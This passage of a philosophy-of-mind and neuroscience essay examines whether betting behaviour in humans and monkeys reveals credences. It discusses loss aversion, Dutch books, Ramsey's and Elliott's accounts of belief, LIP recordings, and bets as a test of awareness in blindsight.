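Almost all these human results come from ratings without payoffs. Adler and Ma left out incentives on purpose, because paying people for accurate probabilities would in effect have trained them to use a particular model of confidence. A known drawback of ratings without payoffs is that people use the scale differently from one another.

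People may differ in what they rate. Navajas and colleagues (2017), in *The idiosyncratic nature of confidence*, asked people to judge the average of a sequence. Most people's ratings reflected the perceived probability of being right, but in about half the group they also reflected how precisely the person could estimate the average. Each person's mixture was stable over weeks. Adler and Ma found that a similar mixture fit their own data worse than a simple rule did, by 3,478 points, so this particular mixture may not hold elsewhere.

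A wager gives everyone the same reason to be careful, but people's bets also depend on their attitudes to money. Suppose a wrong high bet costs $1.50 and a correct one earns an extra $1, so a high bet pays on average when the chance of being right is above 60%. If the bettor feels losses twice as strongly as gains, the penalty counts as $3 and the threshold rises to 3/(3 + 1), or 75%. A person who is 70% sure will then bet low, and an experimenter may mistake this aversion to losses for low confidence.

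Fleming and Dolan (2010) found this kind of effect in *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering*. They varied the stakes independently of the stimulus's visibility, and people's bets changed with the stakes, mostly through a shift in their threshold for betting. When the stimuli were barely visible, their bets also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, which could be mistaken for a loss of awareness.

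Another payment method rewards honest probabilities without this problem. The person states a probability, and the computer then draws a random number between 0 and 100%. If the draw is higher than the stated probability, the person plays a lottery with the drawn chance of winning the prize. Otherwise they win the prize if their answer was right. Someone who is 70% sure but says 90% will sometimes draw 80%, and will then have a 70% chance of winning instead of 80%. Someone who understates their confidence will sometimes get a lottery that is less likely to win than their answer. The prize is the same either way, so it doesn't matter how much the person values it.

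In *Two sides of the same coin*, Lebreton and colleagues (2018) used a mechanism of this kind and varied what people could win or lose. Having money at stake made some aspects of confidence more accurate, but people also reported more confidence when they could win money than when they could lose it, without a matching change in how often they were right. The mechanism should cancel the effect of the prize's value, so the prospect of a gain or loss can apparently affect the confidence judgement itself, as well as the willingness to bet.

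Experimenters can avoid both payoffs and personal rating scales by asking people to make two judgements and say which one they trust more. *Long-term perceptual priors drive confidence bias that favors prior-congruent evidence* (2025) used this method and still found that confidence was biased towards evidence that agreed with people's long-standing expectations. The method only ranks choices, so it can't show whether a person's confidence in either answer is 60% or 90%.

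## What betting accounts of belief require, and what the brain data show

Two people who both say they are "80% sure" may mean different things. Betting accounts of belief give such numbers a fixed meaning by tying them to the prices at which a person would bet. A monkey can't state a price, but it can accept or refuse one, so the sure-bet experiments seem to test whether monkeys have credences.

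### Definition or measurement

De Finetti held that a credence is a disposition to bet at certain prices. On this view, LIP neurons might explain why a monkey bets as it does, but the bets alone determine what its credence is. Ramsey thought that bets measure the degree of a belief, which he called a causal property of the belief, roughly "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it". Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, takes this to mean that beliefs come before preferences and help to cause them. If so, degrees of belief should be something experimenters can look for in the brain.

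The contrast between the two men may be overstated. Lennertz (2025) writes in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?* that it isn't clear that either of them denied that credences are real mental states. They may only have thought that we should understand those states through behaviour.

Elliott puts the link between credence and betting in a formula:

credence = (value of the bet − value of losing) / (value of winning − value of losing).

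Suppose a full drop of juice is worth 10 to a monkey and no juice is worth 0. If the monkey finds a guaranteed drop worth 6 as good as betting on its choice, then its credence in that choice is 0.6.

These numbers measure how much the monkey values the juice, not its volume. Ramsey found a way to measure such values without knowing the subject's other credences. He started with an event that the subject doesn't care about in itself and thinks is as likely as not. Suppose a monkey has learned that a picture means a 50% chance of 1 millilitre of juice, and finds this gamble as good as a sure 0.4 millilitres. Then 0.4 millilitres is worth half as much to it as 1 millilitre. Further gambles can be used to measure the values of other amounts.

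### A certain loss

Suppose a person will pay 0.70 for a bet on left and 0.50 for a bet on right, and each bet pays 1 if it wins. Exactly one direction is correct, so a person who buys both bets spends 1.20 and collects 1, losing 0.20 whichever way the dots move. If the person will instead sell each bet for 0.40, a trader can buy both for 0.80 and collect 1, and the person again loses 0.20. Someone who buys and sells at the same prices can avoid a guaranteed loss only if the two prices add up to 1.

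Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a "Dutch book", and they call credences "coherent" if they don't allow one. Similar arguments lead to the other rules of probability. For example, if the dots might also move up, the price of a bet on "left or up" has to equal the price of "left" plus the price of "up".

The argument assumes that two bets together are worth the sum of their separate values. A person who has just paid 0.70 for a bet on left might notice that buying both bets would guarantee a loss, and refuse to pay 0.50 for the other one. A monkey might value a second drop of juice less than the first, which would make its bets look incoherent even if its beliefs were coherent.

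The argument is also about what credences ought to be like. Ramsey accepted that people can have incoherent beliefs, and Jackson reports that most epistemologists now treat coherence as a requirement for rational credences, not for having credences at all. A monkey that accepted a Dutch book could therefore still have degrees of belief. But those degrees would not be probabilities, and many neuroscientists claim that the brain uses probabilities.

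### The monk and the cockroach

Eriksson and Hájek (2007) imagine a Zen monk who has beliefs but no preferences. He is confident that the mountain across the valley is Everest, but he is indifferent to everything that might happen. No bet appeals to him, so he has no betting prices, yet he seems to have credences. A monkey that has drunk all the juice it wants is a modest real-life case. It may stop working, but it presumably still has expectations about what it sees.

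Some philosophers reply that nobody could be so indifferent. Elliott thinks this reply doesn't help, because people with ordinary desires can also have the same preferences but different beliefs. In the sure-bet task, for example, a monkey that is 82% sure of its choice and one that is 99% sure will both turn down a sure reward worth 79% of the full one. To work out exact credences from preferences, theorists usually have to assume that the subject has preferences among an enormous range of gambles.

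Elliott's own answer is to consider how a person with the same beliefs would act if they had different desires. Suppose one monk has a credence of 0.8 that the mountain is Everest and another has a credence of 0.3. If both began to care about money, only the first would pay 0.50 for a bet that pays 1 if it is Everest. Elliott argues that whenever two people's beliefs differ, there is some set of desires that would lead them to act differently if they both had it.

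He illustrates this with a transparent robot that has one compartment for beliefs and another for desires. The robot's current behaviour may fit many different beliefs. But an engineer could keep the belief compartment fixed, put the desire compartment into every possible state, and see which beliefs fit all the resulting choices.

This seems to rule out defining credence as the set of bets a person would make right now, but it keeps Ramsey's idea that beliefs are states that affect choice. Eriksson and Hájek took the monk example to show that credence is a basic notion that can't be defined in terms of anything else. According to Jackson, Hájek has since given up that view.

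Choices can also fail to follow beliefs. Jackson borrows an example from Meacham and Weisberg (2011): many people know cockroaches are harmless but would sooner leave the room than brush one off their desk. A defender of betting accounts can say that these people hate touching cockroaches, so the choice reflects a desire, not a belief that cockroaches are dangerous. This reply is fair, but it means that no single choice reveals a credence. When Vivar-Lazo and Fetsch moved the high-bet targets further out to discourage high bets, they presumably didn't change what the monkeys believed about the dots.

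Elliott also accepts that people don't follow any existing theory of decision exactly, and asks only that the states in their heads fit the theory closely enough. On this view, a state in a monkey's brain could count as a credence if it is graded, guides bets at different stakes, and can stay the same when the value of the prizes changes. To count as a probability, it should also lead to coherent prices for related bets.

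### More than an order

The evidence that the brain has a graded quantity is good. LIP neurons fired at intermediate rates before Kiani and Shadlen's monkeys opted out, and Zylberberg and Shadlen could decode a graded chance of being right from LIP in monkeys that weren't betting.

However, a credence should do more than rank choices. Elliott assumes that it makes sense to say someone believes one thing much more strongly than another, and probably that they believe it twice as strongly. The sure-bet recordings mostly show a ranking, because the monkeys opted out less often when firing was further from the middle. Yang and Shadlen's experiment with shapes came closer to showing a scale, since LIP firing rose by roughly equal amounts for equal increases in the log odds. But their monkeys only chose between two targets and never showed what odds they would accept. No recording has yet shown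 that equal steps in a neural signal correspond to equal steps in the odds an animal will accept.

To show this, an experimenter would have to vary the stakes. In Kiani and Shadlen's experiment, the ratio of the sure reward to the full one typically stayed within about 0.07 of its average, and the experimenters adjusted it to get enough opt-outs. A monkey that likes the sure target too much will need a smaller sure reward, so even these small differences in stakes can't be treated as an independent test of its credences.

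Suppose an experimenter finds three patterns of LIP activity after which a monkey's choices are right 65%, 75% and 85% of the time. If the monkey values juice in proportion to its volume, it should bet on its choice after all three patterns when the sure reward is 60% as large as the reward for a correct bet. It should bet after only the last two patterns when the sure reward is 70%, and after only the last when it is 80%. A monkey that has practised with sure rewards of 60% and 80% should also bet correctly the first time it is offered 70%, provided it can tell how large that reward is. The same signal would then account for the monkey's bets at every size of sure reward.

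Fleming and Dolan varied the stakes in human participants and mostly found that the threshold for betting shifted, as a betting account predicts. But they recorded no neurons, so the study can't show whether the internal signal stayed the same while the threshold moved.

### Probability apart from value

If a monkey is 70% sure and the experimenter doubles the reward for a correct choice, the bet is worth twice as much to the monkey, but the monkey should still be 70% sure. In this laboratory version of Elliott's robot, the experimenter keeps the monkey's belief fixed by showing the same dots and changes its desire by offering more juice.

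LIP firing on its own doesn't pass this test, since Rorie and colleagues found that it also depends on the size of the rewards. The partly separate signals of accuracy and expected reward in the frontal eye field and caudate nucleus are more encouraging. But the monkeys in these experiments weren't betting on their choices, and in the sure-bet recordings the reward for a correct choice didn't vary. An experiment is still needed that combines betting with varied rewards and checks whether the signal that predicts the bet stays the same when only the rewards change.

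Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2008), in *Neurobiology of Decision Making*, give a reason to doubt that the brain keeps probability separate. They argue that the brain's job is to choose between actions, not to work out how likely each state of the world is. In their account, evidence, prior odds, rewards and the penalty for delay all either feed into the decision variable or move the bound. The decision variable is useful for making a choice, but it no longer measures how probable anything is.

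They call this argument speculative and say they aren't against Bayesian ideas in general. They dispute the claim that the brain explicitly calculates a probability for each possible state of the world, keeps these probabilities as a separate quantity, and consults them to make decisions. They don't know of any experimental result that requires this. When people judge the slant of a surface from both texture and depth, for example, the brain could make one estimate from each cue and average the two, giving more weight to the more reliable one.

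How much it matters if a brain mixes probability and value depends on the betting account. If credences are just dispositions to bet, the brain can mix the two in any way that produces the right betting prices. Ramsey's account requires a state that could stay the same while desires change. That state must be recoverable from neural activity, but it doesn't need its own neurons, since a later stage can separate two signals if different neurons mix them in different proportions. The LIP recordings made during bets don't show that the state is recoverable.

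People may not completely separate the two either. If the confidence reported by subjects in Lebreton and colleagues' study reflects their credences, those credences depended partly on whether the subjects stood to win or lose money.

### Related bets

Coherence is the least tested of these requirements. In the sure-bet task, a monkey gets one offer per trial, on whether its own choice is right, and never has to price a bet on the direction it rejected. Incoherence requires at least two prices, so these experiments could not have detected it.

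The drift-diffusion model keeps a single total, so anything that makes "left" more probable makes "right" less probable by the same amount, which would make some coherence automatic. In a race model, a monkey that priced each direction by its own accumulator alone could easily pay 0.70 for a bet on one and 0.50 for a bet on the other. The positive evidence bias in people's confidence makes this more plausible. But people in those experiments rated their confidence only in the answer they had chosen, so we don't know what they would have paid for a bet on the other one.

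Li and Ma's experiment with three clouds of dots comes closer, because it shows how people treat the options they reject. The participants' confidence ratings would make poor betting prices, but they gave only one rating per trial and had no money at stake. They might set coherent prices if asked to bet on each cloud separately.

Yang and Shadlen's shape task offers another possible test. According to Shadlen and colleagues, the monkeys treated each shape as adding a roughly fixed amount of evidence, whatever the other shapes were. This would be correct in Kira and colleagues' later version of the task, but not in Yang and Shadlen's, where the computer selected the shapes before it picked the rewarded target.

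Suppose each trial has only two shapes, each equally likely to have a weight of 0.9 or −0.9. When a given shape has a weight of 0.9, red is rewarded 74% of the time, which is odds of about 2.9 to 1. A monkey that treats two such shapes as separate pieces of evidence will multiply 2.9 by 2.9 and conclude that red has an 89% chance of being rewarded, when the true chance is 98%.

The monkey's estimate is wrong but not yet incoherent, since it could give green the remaining 11%. Incoherence would appear if the monkey also had to bet on the shapes. Its way of combining them assumes that each shape is independently 0.9 on 74% of trials when red pays and 26% when green pays. Both shapes should then be 0.9 on about 31% of all trials, because (0.74² + 0.26²)/2 is about 0.31. The actual figure is 25%, and the monkey has seen enough trials to learn this. If it set one price from its experience of the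 shapes and another from its way of combining them, it would be open to a Dutch book.

Bets on the direction, placed before any dots appear, would be easier to arrange. Hanks and colleagues' monkeys weighed the evidence as if the common direction came up about 64% of the time, when it came up 80%. Perhaps they believed it was 64%, which would be mistaken but coherent. But if they would accept odds based on 80% before the dots appeared, they would be using one credence to bet and another to judge the motion. We can't tell which is true from their choices alone.

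### Degree of belief or learned reward

Kiani and Shadlen connect their result to an old dispute about probability. Frequentists held that a hypothesis is either true or false, and used probability only to describe how often a method of testing hypotheses goes wrong. Bayesians used it to describe degrees of belief in the hypothesis itself. Kiani and Shadlen think the brain fits the Bayesian view. They argue that even after a monkey has decided between left and right, its LIP neurons still carry a graded quantity that represents the monkey's degree of belief.

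The same paper also gives a more deflationary explanation, that the monkeys could have learned by association which combinations of firing rate and elapsed time tend to lead to juice. Over the 150,558 trials they did between them, the two monkeys could have learned that choosing a direction in one internal state earns juice 60% of the time, and that the sure target is a better option in that state. They would not have needed a concept of probability or to think about their own decisions. Kiani and Shadlen call this a low-level explanation and say that it removes the need for one based on metacognition, or thinking about one's own thoughts.

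The internal signal behind the monkey's bets could be either a degree of belief or a cue that the monkey has learned to associate with juice. The trials with identical dots rule out a simpler kind of learning, in which the monkey links the dots themselves to reward.

Both descriptions could be true of the same state. People learn many of their credences from how often things happen, and a credence about rain is still a credence if it came from watching clouds. The important question is whether the monkey can use what it has learned for other purposes. If it has learned only when to look at the sure target, it will need new practice when the sure reward shrinks from 80% to 60% of the full one. But if it has a credence of 0.7 in its choice, it should start betting on that choice as soon as it knows the new size. Kiani and Shadlen didn't test this, so their result fits both readings, though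 the deflationary one assumes less.

Shadlen and colleagues' argument from the year before makes the belief reading harder to defend in one respect. A monkey that doesn't know the strength of the motion can't add up log odds directly. With the earlier drifts of 0.5 and 2, a rise of 0.1 in the total could change the log odds by either 0.1 or 0.4. The monkey also can't use an average value for all the evidence, because the motion strength stays the same throughout the trial. Shadlen and colleagues conclude that the bound doesn't correspond to any one probability of being right.

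But they also accept that the brain could approximate the probability by taking elapsed time into account, as Kiani and Shadlen's model of the bets does. Their argument is therefore a good one against the view that the brain stores a probability and updates it with each new piece of evidence, but a weaker one against credences, because a total of the evidence and a sense of time could together guide bets just as a probability would.

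### Does the monkey believe that the dots moved left?

We also speak of simply believing something, without attaching a number. Philosophers disagree about how this full belief relates to credence. Some think a full belief is just a credence above some threshold, and others think a credence is a full belief about what is probable. In an exchange with Julia Staffel, Roger Clarke treats belief as a special case of credence, as a circle is a special case of an ellipse (Clarke and Staffel 2022, *Are Credences Different from Beliefs?*).

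In *Belief In Psyontology*, Weisberg (2020) uses cognitive psychology to argue that we have both outright beliefs and credences, and that neither is more fundamental. On this view, saying that someone believes something isn't just a loose way of saying that they have a high credence in it.

The recordings from LIP are compatible with this view, but also with the other theories of belief discussed here. Zylberberg and Shadlen found that one pattern of activity best predicts which direction the monkey will choose and another best predicts whether it will be right. A brain could therefore have both an all-or-nothing commitment and a graded estimate, but choosing a direction isn't the same as believing that the motion goes that way. With no coherent motion, a monkey still has to look left or right to have any chance of juice, much as a person can call "heads" without believing that the coin will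 land that way.

Monkeys are a harder case for Lennertz, who defends the view that every credence is a thought about how strongly the evidence supports something. A common objection is that animals and young children seem to have degrees of confidence without a concept of probability. If credences require that concept, even a monkey whose bets are perfectly coherent might not have any credences. Elliott avoids this problem by separating a belief's strength from what it is about. For example, he is confident that he will never be a karaoke world champion, and that belief is about his voice, not probabilities. On his view, a monkey needs only a belief about the dots, held more or less strongly, to have a credence.

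### Seeing with confidence

Even if the monkey has a credence, that credence could be about the dots or about its own decision. Bets can't show which, because "the dots moved left" and "my choice of left was correct" are true on the same trials, and betting on either earns the same juice.

Morrison (2023), in *Third-personal evidence for perceptual confidence*, thinks that conscious perception itself assigns degrees of confidence to the properties we see. For example, a distant trail marker can look probably blue, and then more definitely blue as one walks towards it. The more popular view is that perception presents the marker as blue, or as some colour within a range, and that doubt arises afterwards. Similarly, a speedometer can point to 5 miles per hour without indicating any uncertainty, though a driver who thinks it is unreliable may still doubt the reading.

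Morrison considers the existing scientific evidence supportive but not decisive. He finds it implausible that perception assigns confidence to our decisions, since we see things like trail markers and cars rather than the quality of our judgements about them. Bets about decisions therefore don't help much.

Evidence that visual cortex carries a probability distribution is more relevant, but it is also compatible with the popular view. The brain might use a distribution early on and discard it before conscious experience, or send it to the areas that control behaviour without it ever affecting experience. To support Morrison's view, an experiment would have to link the distribution to what people consciously see as well as to what they do.

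### Can a bet reveal awareness?

Persaud, McLeod and Cowey (2007) proposed using bets as an objective test of awareness. If people answer better than chance but fail to bet on their correct answers, they presumably don't know that they know. One of their subjects, GY, had blindsight. After damage to his visual cortex, he said he saw nothing in part of his visual field, yet he guessed correctly whether something was there about 70% of the time. He bet high on only about half of his correct answers.

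Critics such as Schurger and Sher (2008) objected that people may bet low because they dislike losing, even when they are aware of what they saw. The experimenter may then conclude that they saw nothing.

Loss aversion alone would make people bet high less often, whether they were right or wrong. It is better evidence of missing awareness if a person bets high no more often after right answers than after wrong ones. But this measure can also mislead, since Fleming and Dolan found that the size of the stakes can weaken the link between bets and accuracy.

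Morrison suggests that blindsight patients who say they are blind may have visual experiences that assign very low confidence to everything in the affected area. If so, awareness might be a matter of degree, and a yes-or-no verdict based on bets would be misleading even if people treated gains and losses alike.

Betting well doesn't prove that an animal is aware of its uncertainty either. If a monkey can learn to opt out by linking its internal states to juice rewards, it might do so without feeling unsure. Kiani and Shadlen leave this question open, but they suggest that an animal that does consciously feel more or less certain might base that feeling on signals like the ones they found in LIP.
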